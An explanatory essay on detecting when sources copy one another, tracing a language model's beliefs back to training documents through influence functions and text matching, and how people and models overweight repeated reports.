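Suppose two websites, A and B, each list the opening years of many bridges. Let *p* be the probability that an independent site gives a particular year for a particular bridge, and *c* the share of a copying site's entries that it copies.

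1. Site A gives some year. If B works independently, it gives the same year with probability *p*.
2. If B copies from A, it gives the same year for certain when it copies this entry, and with probability *p* when it doesn't. Together that makes *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.
3. Dividing the second probability by the first shows that a match multiplies the odds of copying by (1 − *c*) + *c*/*p*.
4. If the sites give different years, B can't have copied this entry, so the odds shrink by a factor of 1 − *c*.

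The rarer an answer is among independent sites, the more strongly a match suggests copying. In their test on real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that independent sources are right 80% of the time, that their errors spread evenly over 100 wrong values, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. The probability *p* that an independent source gives a particular year is then 0.8 for the right year and 0.002 for each wrong one.

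| What the two sites say about a bridge | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same right year | multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong year | multiplied by about 400 |
| Different years | multiplied by 0.2 |

Suppose there is a 20% prior chance that one site copied the other (odds of 0.25), and the two sites give the same year for eight of ten bridges. Each shared correct year multiplies the odds by 1.2, each shared error by 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. If all eight shared years are right, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.043, so the probability of copying falls to 4%. If two of the eight are wrong, the sites agree just as often, but the odds of copying become 0.25 × 1.2⁶ × 400² × 0.2², or about 4,800 to 1.

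Using this requires knowing which years are wrong, which may be impossible to tell before discounting the copies. Dong and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They first estimate how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent, allowing that any shared value may be true or false. Then they count votes for each value, weighting each source's vote by the probability that it reached the value independently of the sources already counted. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, they get about 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes instead of three. The value with the most votes is treated as true in the next round, and the rounds continue until the winners stop changing.

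In their small example, five databases list where five computer scientists work. Three place a researcher named Halevy at the University of Washington, but two of those three copied the other. The other two databases correctly list Google. A plain vote would therefore pick the wrong employer, three to two. After the first round of discounting, Google leads by 1.3 votes to 1.24. This narrow lead changes which shared values count as mistakes, so the estimated probability that the two databases listing Google had copied each other drops from 0.87 to 0.18. In the next round, Google wins by 1.85 to 1.25.

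The real data came from 877 online bookstores' author lists for 1,263 computer science books. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 of these books. The most common author list was right for 71. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83, and also giving more weight to accurate stores raised it to 87. Weighting by accuracy without looking for copies reached only 79. The researchers checked only the author lists, so this test can't show whether the stores the method picked out had really copied one another.

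The method's main weakness is that some mistakes are easy to make independently. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015), several sources name New York City as the capital of New York State. The match counts heavily toward copying because the calculation assumes 50 equally likely wrong answers, but many people would make that mistake on their own. If half of all wrong pages about the bridge would give 1912 without copying, *p* is 0.1 instead of 0.002, and a shared 1912 multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for popular errors, but it requires knowing or estimating how popular each error is.

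"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a shared error, but it's less rare among independent writers than it looks if some of them got it by mistranslating the same Farsi word. According to Retraction Watch, investigators call such phrases "fingerprints" and use them to find the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. A program called the Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million articles for them every week. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, such screening finds only errors that somebody already knows about.

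Copiers can also disguise themselves. Dong and colleagues simulated a group of sources that tried to get a false value accepted against 25 other sources. When the group's members copied all their other entries from one member, even a group of 1,000 failed. When they copied only half of those entries and filled in the rest at random, six members were enough to succeed.

A shared mistake can reveal copying even if it is unrelated to the claim in question. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, examined a famous physics paper with 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. A four-digit page number can go wrong in thousands of ways, so almost all the repeats must come from copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury also estimate that only about a fifth of the people who cited the paper had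 read it, but this inference is weaker, since people can copy a reference and still read the paper. In the bridge example, if forty pages misspell the engineer's name in the same way, the year they give was probably copied too.

Shared mistakes don't show who copied whom, and two sites with the same wrong year may both have copied a third. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) lists such cases among the kinds of dependence that a search for direct copying can miss. Who copied whom matters little for a model's confidence in the year, because the year comes from one original source either way.

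The same test works on language models, but the results are similarly ambiguous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. This may be because the questions they still get wrong each have one especially tempting wrong answer.

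### Too much agreement

Complete agreement can be a sign of copying, since ten independent writers who are each right 70% of the time would all agree only 2.8% of the time. If the writers were equally likely beforehand to have all copied one report or to have worked independently, ten matching reports make copying about 97% likely.

On the same assumptions, confidence in 1911 rises with the first few matching reports and then falls.

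| Matching reports | Probability that they are copies | Confidence in 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (no evidence yet) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.70 |

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a different setting. They imagine a Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy, and a laboratory test for British clay that is right 70% of the time. In 1% of pots, an additive makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. After twenty, it is down to about 62%, because a pot without the additive would almost certainly have tested negative at least once by then. It eventually falls to 50%, because the test gives no information about the origin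 of a pot with the additive. Confidence in the bridge's date, by contrast, stops falling at 0.70 because the columnist's memory is still some evidence.

Gunn and colleagues apply this to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They think this explains another rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew court, which acquitted any defendant its judges unanimously condemned.

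A dissenting report can therefore raise confidence. If one of the ten pages says 1912, they can't all be exact copies of one report. If the only other possibility is that all ten writers worked independently, a nine-to-one split justifies 99.9% confidence in 1911, compared with 71% for ten matching reports. But the dissent usually leaves open a third possibility, that nine pages copied one column while the tenth writer worked alone, and in that case the evidence is evenly balanced between 1911 and 1912.

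How strongly unanimity suggests copying also depends on the error rate of independent writers. Ten people who each read a date off a plaque correctly 99% of the time would all agree about 90% of the time, so their agreement is hardly a sign of copying. On an obscure subject, nobody may have measured that error rate.

### Shared wording and shared details

Most detectors in practical use compare texts. Metales and colleagues, in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much copying such a detector finds in the news, using 200,000 English articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. The detector broke the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they had at least 60% of their runs in common, counting each distinct run once. (Two articles with 400 runs each would need to share 300, out of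 500 distinct runs.)

The detector found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many matching articles would have been outside it. The researchers labeled 150 linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant and found that 123 were dependent. Most of these were news agency stories, articles shared by newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The other 27 pairs matched only because of boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices.

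Metales and colleagues tested what the detector missed by making their own copies of 200 articles. They edited some the way newspapers edit agency stories, by removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The detector linked 92% of these to the original. They also had three language models rewrite each article while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of these 600 rewrites to the original.

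Even a detector that catches 92% of copies can leave some to be counted as separate sources. If it misses copies independently of one another, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

#### Looking for new names and figures

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the people, places and numbers. A reporter who covers an event independently tends to add new ones, such as another witness. Metales and colleagues therefore measured the share of names, figures and quotations in a later article that did not appear in an earlier one, and treated the later article as a copy if that share was below 40%.

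This worked well on AI rewrites. The researchers compared them with 100 pairs of articles that two of them had separately judged to be independent reports of the same event. A randomly chosen rewrite had a lower share of new details than a randomly chosen independent report 98% to 99% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.98–0.99). With the 40% cutoff, the test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent reports. When the researchers told a model to add a few invented details, the test still caught 74% of the rewrites. A standard comparison of word frequencies separated rewrites from independent reports about as well, so counting names may matter less than looking beyond exact phrases.

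The test did much worse on copying by journalists. The researchers found 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, and the test flagged only 17% of them. Journalists who work from a press release often add a local name or figure. Counting shared five-word runs ranked these pairs better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with about 0.6 for the names test, because some journalists keep long passages. But all 63 pairs scored far below the first detector's cutoff.

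More fundamentally, the test classifies whole articles, while confidence concerns single claims. A page about the bridge might name the current mayor, quote two residents and give this year's traffic figures, but take the opening year from the column. The test would classify the page as an independent report, which would be right for most of its contents but wrong for the opening year.

Better text detectors exist, and they are improving. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) used reprinted stories from historical news wires to show that neural networks find many near-copies that methods based on shared runs of words miss. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which six teams searched for the scientific papers that language models had drawn on to write plagiarized text. The teams clearly beat the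 organizers' baseline methods.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, measure how much shorter the description of a document can be when the suspected source is available. On a set of AI-written plagiarism, their method found 97% of the reused texts, and 92% of the texts it flagged were real cases. It flagged only 0.125% of pairs of news articles about the same event. But some of those articles may well have used the same agency story, in which case the low figure partly reflects missed copying.

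#### When wording and origin point in different directions

Bara tested how a similarity filter performs when a report's wording gives no hint of its source. For each of 200 made-up companies, a language model wrote four reports on revenue. The four reports came from a single memo in half of the conditions and from four separate memos in the other half. Bara then kept each report's revenue estimate but replaced its written explanation with stock text, using either similar or different vocabulary across the four. The filter grouped reports with similar explanations and treated each group as one source.

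The filter grouped texts mainly by their wording rather than by the memo they came from. Changing from similar to different vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which is small enough to be chance. Adjusting the filter's strictness didn't help. At every setting, it either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

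These mistakes affected the final estimates. When reports from one memo were worded differently, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often than when the reports were worded similarly.

The result partly follows from the design, because the stock text contained nothing from the memos and the filter had almost no chance to detect which memo a report came from. Bara calls the experiment a deliberately artificial stress test and makes no claim about how often wording and origin conflict in ordinary text. A filter that also compared the revenue estimates might have done better, because reports based on the same memo share its error. The experiment does show that someone could easily fool this kind of filter by having a language model reword one report many times.

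### Which circular domains leave traces

Copying is easiest to detect where writers cite one another. Greenberg could trace the claim about muscle disease through citations, even though each paper worded it differently. Citations can mislead, as many citations of Porter and Jick's letter did, but they at least give an investigator a place to start.

Errors reveal copying only to someone who recognizes them as errors. "Brazilian aardvark" is such an odd name for a coati that two people are unlikely to have invented it separately, so almost any page that uses it must derive from the student's edit to Wikipedia. A reader who thought it was an old local name would expect many writers to know it and would not suspect copying.

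Dong and colleagues' method needs disagreement between sources to identify wrong values. If every source gives the same year, that year wins the vote and counts as true, and sharing it multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. The method would therefore treat a single unanimous error much like a well-established fact. Copying is easier to suspect when many claims are unanimous. If independent writers would get a fifth of such claims wrong, complete agreement on 100 of them multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million.

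The bridge example is close to the worst case for detecting copying. All thousand pages give the same year, none cites a source, and 400 are worded differently from the rest. The other 600 are recognizable reprints, which is some evidence of hidden copying among the 400. Shared errors in other details could help more. If the pages also gave the bridge's length, and the engineer's drawings showed that they were all wrong by the same odd amount, that would be strong evidence of a shared source, even if the drawings didn't show when the bridge opened.

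Some dependence between sources leaves no trace in their reports. Comparing the French and American statements about uranium from Niger would not have shown that both relied on the same forged documents. Metales and colleagues likewise found that their detectors could not identify sources that had agreed on a false claim without copying each other's articles.

A search that finds copying is therefore much more informative than a search that finds none. The test for new names and figures flagged 17% of the articles from a shared source and 1% of the independent ones. If the probability that two articles are dependent is 50% before the test, a flag raises it to about 94%, while no flag lowers it only to about 46%.

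## Tracing a model's belief back to its training documents

Comparing pages can show that they depend on one another, but not that a model got the year 1911 from any of them. To investigate that, the developer can search every training document for the date, calculate how a particular page changed the weights during training, or train a second model without certain pages and compare the answers.

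The most direct way to test whether a document caused a model's belief is to remove the document, retrain the model and ask the same question again. Doing this for each of billions of documents is infeasible, so researchers use data attribution methods, which estimate which training documents caused an output with less computation.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

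The inputs are the trained weights, a question with its answer *a*, and a candidate document *d*. The output is one number:

influence of *d* on *a* = g(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*d*).

1. g(*d*) is the document's gradient. It has one entry per weight, which gives the change in the model's penalty on the document as that weight changes. Training on the document pushes the weights in the direction that lowers this penalty.
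2. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the penalty on the whole corpus curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the corpus holds the weights firmly.
3. g(*a*) is the same kind of gradient for the answer. Multiplying it entry by entry with the result of step 2, and adding up, estimates how much the push helps the answer.

A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

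For a large model, H is far too big to invert, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as separate. They also needed the documents' gradients, but calculating these for a whole corpus would take as much computation as pre-training, and a developer would have to repeat it for each new question. The researchers shared the work among many questions and scanned at least 10 million passages, a fraction of the corpus. In some runs they scored only the 10,000 passages that shared the most relevant words with the question, which can miss a passage that makes the same point in other words.

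For eight questions that Grosse and colleagues examined in detail, no passage had an influence score above 1 and few scored above 0.1, so the answers seem to have come from many passages together. The scores also depended heavily on word order, falling to almost nothing when the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question. A passage that says "1911 was the year the bridge opened" might therefore score close to zero when a model completes "the bridge opened in" with "1911".

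The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the penalty, but developers of large models normally stop before that. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a modified training objective, not against real retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting documents.

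### Comparing gradients across a whole corpus

A developer who expects many questions can calculate each document's gradient once, compress it and store it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) did this for an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training corpus. The method, TrackStar, reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for components that are large for nearly every passage, and scales the result to a standard length. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. For each question, TrackStar ranks the passages by how closely their stored gradients align with the question's.

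How well these methods work depends heavily on how many sentences they search. Chang and colleagues tested whether each method could find a sentence stating a given fact. They scored it by dividing one by the rank of the first correct sentence and averaging over the facts. TRAK (2023), an earlier method, did reasonably well with about 300 distractors, scoring 0.401, but scored 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar scored 0.365 in the larger test.

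Attribution methods also become less accurate when many documents state the same fact, which is a problem for anyone using them to investigate copying. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with 50 documents, a perfect method would rank those 50 at the top. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

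Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two ordinary design choices. The methods average over every token in a document, although only a few tokens carry the fact. They also use the standard training penalty, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives to the token. At *p* = 0.99 that factor is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact hardly register. (A much-repeated claim is likely to be well learned, which may be part of why repetition does so much damage.)

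Removing the factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark of facts, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The model's accuracy fell by 40% with the corrected version of TRAK, compared with 8% with the original, so the corrected version had found documents that had more effect on its accuracy.

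### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces a model's response to training documents without using gradients. It searches the training data for the longest stretches of the response that appear there word for word. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. The user sees the response with the matching stretches highlighted and the documents beside it.

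The search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. It is this fast because the developers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically beforehand, like the index of a book. The system runs on one machine without graphics processors, though it needs 40 terabytes of fast storage.

If a model says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training page that contains those words and judge whether the page is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching page as a cause of the response or as evidence for it. The display also shows only ten randomly chosen matches, even if 600 reprints contain the same sentence and the underlying index can count them all.

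Exact matching often fails when text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Short snippets often survived intact, but longer ones broke into fragments that appear in many files, and the true source no longer ranked first. Highlighted matches can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus.

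### Forty copies of one claim

Suppose the corpus contains forty copies of the column about the bridge and nothing else on the subject. Suppose also that without any copies the model would spread its guess evenly over a hundred years, and that this background guess carries as much weight as one page. With *n* copies, the probability it gives to 1911 is then

(*n* + 0.01) / (*n* + 1).

| Copies removed | Probability of 1911 | Drop, in percentage points |
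|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | – |
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 95.3% | 2.3 |
| 39 | 50.5% | 47.1 |
| 40 | 1% | 96.6 |

Removing any single copy changes almost nothing, so a developer who tested the forty copies one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The forty individual effects add up to 2.4 points, but removing all forty copies together has an effect of 96.6 points, about forty times as large.

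Influence scores have this flaw because the standard score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives a correction for identical copies in simple linear classifiers. The corrected estimate of the effect of removing *k* copies is the summed score divided by 1 − *kh*, where *h* measures how strongly one copy pulls the fitted answer toward itself. The same correction works for the bridge, where *h* is 1/41. The summed influence is 2.36 points, and dividing it by 1 − 40/41 gives 96.6.

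When a developer adds documents, multiplying the first copy's effect by the number of copies instead overestimates their combined effect. The first copy raises the probability of 1911 from 1% to 50.5%, and forty times that gain would be nearly 2,000 percentage points, when the most it can rise is 99.

Comparing groups by their summed scores is sometimes good enough. Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets and retrained a simple classifier each time. The summed scores were usually too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. With copies, even the order can be wrong, because how far the sum falls short depends on what else supports the answer. If forty other pages also gave 1911, removing the forty copies would lower its probability by only 1.2 points. The copies' summed scores would be 0.6 points in that corpus and 2.4 in the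 original, a fourfold difference, while the true effects differ by a factor of 81.

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for every pair of documents in a group. The term is large when two documents change the answer in similar ways, as copies do. In tests on six combinations of dataset and small model, the new scores predicted the effects of removing groups much better than summed scores did. Heo and colleagues also used the term to choose training data for an 8-billion-parameter language model, but did not check its predictions at that size by removing groups and retraining.

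For the bridge, the useful score is one for the column and all the pages derived from it, taken as a group. It indicates whether the model would still say 1911 if the columnist had never written about the bridge. The developer has to know which pages belong in the group before calculating the score.

### Influence is not evidence

A large group score for the column would show that the column caused the model's belief, but not that the belief is well supported, since the columnist was writing from memory. An engineer's signed record that appears once in the corpus might have almost no influence, even though it would be the best evidence available. Influence scores describe how training changed the model's weights and do not measure the strength of evidence, which depends on the likelihood ratio.

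The most influential documents often don't state the fact in question. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Keyword search returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, while the keyword passages raised it by 0.83.

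Many of the influential passages seem to affect the model's answer by making it more familiar. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "présent", one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was only available in English. For a question about where an Ethiopian runner named Alemayehu died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. However, Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew larger and trained for longer.

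In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this more strictly by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and selected 3,221 facts linking two names that appeared together at least ten times, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model knew roughly 660 of them. They then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names of a known fact, along with many sentences that contained just one, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did not know 261 of the facts the first had known, but it still got the other 400 or so right.

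For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, a method related to EK-FAC should have ranked those sentences highly. Only 19% of its top ten sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The models were small and of an old design, so newer ones may behave differently.

To judge the evidence for a claim, a developer should start with the documents that state it, then use influence to check whether they affected the model. Sometimes there will be no such documents. Among the wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced, only 28.5% had a passage stating the answer in the top ten, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. Most of the other 71.5% looked like guesses from partial information, which would leave no copying to correct for.

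### Recording sources before training

Tracing would be easier if developers kept the link between text and source. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, criticize the normal practice of training on text separated from its origin, and propose models that produce citations along with their answers. They also warn that readers may trust an answer more when it has a citation, even if they never check the citation.

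In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) built such a model on synthetic data. They gave each document a unique identifier, trained the model to associate the identifier with the document's contents, and then fine-tuned it to cite a supporting document on request. The citations were faithful, and the model predicted text about as well as before. The method depended on training with several variations of each document, which would increase the compute needed for a full corpus.

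A citation of this kind identifies a document, which may not be the original source. A model trained on a thousand pages about the bridge could correctly cite a different one each time without revealing that they all come from one column. Giving every page derived from the column the same identifier would solve this, but the developer would have to identify the copies before training.

Developers could also put a page's web address or publisher in front of its text. But judging by the experiments with random markers, a model would mainly learn which publishers agree with the rest of the corpus.

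Provenance is also used in research on paying people for training data, where someone might split one contribution among forty accounts to collect forty payments. Bara, Burnat and Davidson (2026) deal with this by giving credit to clusters of contributions, grouped on the basis of evidence, rather than to individual accounts. Forty copies of one source should be treated the same way. But a cluster's fair share of the money may not match how much information it adds to a belief, and the paper treats these as separate problems.

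### A pipeline for one domain

A developer could combine these methods to estimate how well sourced a whole domain is, such as the history of small-town bridges. Most of the parts exist, but the complete pipeline is a proposal.

1. **Collect the documents that state each claim.** Researchers have demonstrated this step. Keyword search and exact matching work on very large corpora, and a second model can check whether a passage really states the claim. Chang and colleagues used such a checker and found by hand that it was wrong for 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. Finding every relevant page is harder than finding one, however, and a count of roots needs nearly all of them.
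2. **Follow citations and links back to the roots.** Greenberg did this by hand for one medical claim. Doing it automatically for thousands of claims on ordinary web pages is still a proposal, and a program would also have to check that each root makes the same claim as its copies.
3. **Merge the copies.** Detectors handle reprints well, but they are much less reliable when journalists rework a shared source.
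4. **Test whether the model depends on a root.** The developer removes everything that descends from the root and retrains, or estimates the result with a group score. Sindlinger and colleagues showed that retraining works for small models, and their whole study took 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time. Their largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Olmo 3 trained on, so for a large model the developer would have to rely on group scores that nobody has checked at that scale.
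5. **Estimate the effective number of sources.** The formula is simple, but it needs the correlation between the sources' errors. Bara could measure that for artificial memos because the true revenues were known. For real bridges, the developer might check a sample of dates against municipal archives and see how often separate roots make the same mistake. This is a proposal.
6. **Store the result as a label for the domain.** This is also a proposal. The label would have to reach the model somehow, and the model or another program would have to recognize which questions it applies to.

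The label should give the share of claims that rest on a single root, not just the average number of roots per claim. Suppose a developer samples 100 claims about bridges and finds that 70 have one root, 20 have two and 10 have five. The average is 1.6 roots, which describes none of the claims. Reporting that 70% of claims in the domain rest on a single root would be more useful. Ideally, the label would also include the usual kind of root.

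A domain label will still be wrong for some individual claims. If our bridge were among the few with five good roots, the model would be less confident about the bridge's date than the evidence warrants. Labeling each claim separately would avoid this, but a developer could probably afford that only for claims that users often ask about.

### Where the pipeline fails

Most outsiders can't use these tracing methods. OLMoTrace works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. Many other developers keep theirs secret, so users would have to trust a published label without being able to check it. Even a developer's own tracing may be incomplete, since Grosse and colleagues traced only what models learned in pre-training, and later training can change which answer a model gives.

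Missing citations are a more basic problem. The 400 rewritten pages about the bridge name no source, so a program that follows links would mistake each one for an original source. The problem is worse if a chatbot wrote one of the pages from memory, because the date then passed from the column to the page through the chatbot's weights, and no one could have recorded the column as the source.

Records of sources can also be false, as many citations of Porter and Jick's letter are. If developers rewarded pages for having their own sources, websites would have a reason to invent visits to the archive. Forty pages that did so would count as forty independent sources unless someone checked the archive's visitor book.

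Bara notes that even a verified list of each report's roots does not show how strongly a shared root makes the reports' errors agree, and that the list can miss other shared causes. Ten historians may visit ten different archives but read newspapers that all copied the same misprinted press notice. Or they may share a habit, such as taking the date on a foundation stone for the opening date. If such causes give their errors a correlation of 0.1, the ten historians are worth about five independent sources, even though a perfect record of who read what would list ten.

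## What models do when they are shown copies

Researchers have tested how models handle repeated reports in a prompt, mostly using invented claims so that knowledge from training does not interfere. People are a useful comparison because they often handle repeated reports badly too.

### How people treat repeated reports

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated hints. One group saw four independent hints, A, B, C and D. The other group saw A and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. This second group could work out the original hints with simple arithmetic, and should have given each a weight of one quarter. Someone who just averages the four messages gives A a weight of five eighths.

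The researchers scored each participant from 0 (correct weights) to 1 (plain averaging). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate hints. A score of 0.68 means giving A about half the total weight, twice the correct share. The median was still 0.65 in a version with roughly double the earnings, but it fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants had the necessary skills but approached the problem wrongly, and that drawing their attention to the overlap changed their estimates a lot.

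Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran an experiment closer to reading the news. Three equal groups, 240 people in total, read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. The first group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and one pessimistic article. The second group read the same five articles, except that the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. The third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

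Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had mostly noticed who was cited, and the result held even among those who identified every source correctly.

Trusting the repeated expert could be reasonable if journalists choose their experts carefully. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, in which every supporting essay gave the same six facts. Four separate sources raised agreement by 12 points and one repeated source by 11. Asking participants to identify the sources before giving their rating made little difference. In a fourth experiment, people said that independent sources were more believable, then immediately treated independent and repeated sources alike. They did discount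 repetition when the claim was about something a person could witness directly.

So people can know that copies are weaker evidence, notice the copies, and still not use that knowledge.

### Repetition against credibility

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how language models choose between conflicting documents. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and asked which answer was right. They measured the probability the models gave each answer, first without naming any sources and then with each table credited to an invented source. They showed each pair of tables in both orders.

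All 13 models favored a fact with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two different users each posted the same table. Every model now favored the users' answer, and the average shift from the ordinary one-against-one comparison was 33.9 percentage points.
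- **One user, the same table twice.** The average shift was 30.0 points, and again every model favored the repeated answer.
- **Two users, one table.** The prompt named both users above a single table. The average shift was only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government agency.

The models responded almost five times as strongly to a repeat of one user's table as to a second user's name, even though the repeat adds no new source and a second user who agrees might. They apparently reacted to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

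Adding the instruction "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. In tests that set a government agency against an unattributed claim, this training, combined with a prompt to consider the sources, cut the effect by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

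The training used only newspapers and private individuals, so the result for government agencies suggests that the model learned something general about repetition. But the repeated tables were identical, so the test does not show whether the training would help with paraphrases. The researchers also read the probabilities directly, without letting the models reason first.

### Three reprints of one report

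In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge whether claims were true. The central test presented 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, in short reports from invented outlets. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the reports distinguished the two. The relevant measure is therefore how much three copies raise the acceptance rate above the rate for one report.

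| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
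| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as strong confirmation. A note saying that all three reports came from one wire story barely changed their answers. Llama 3.2 responded to repetition only when the copies appeared under different outlets' names, while phi4 also responded to repetition from a single outlet. More copies did not always raise acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4 with ten identical reports. Metales and colleagues found that prompt length could not explain the drop for phi4.

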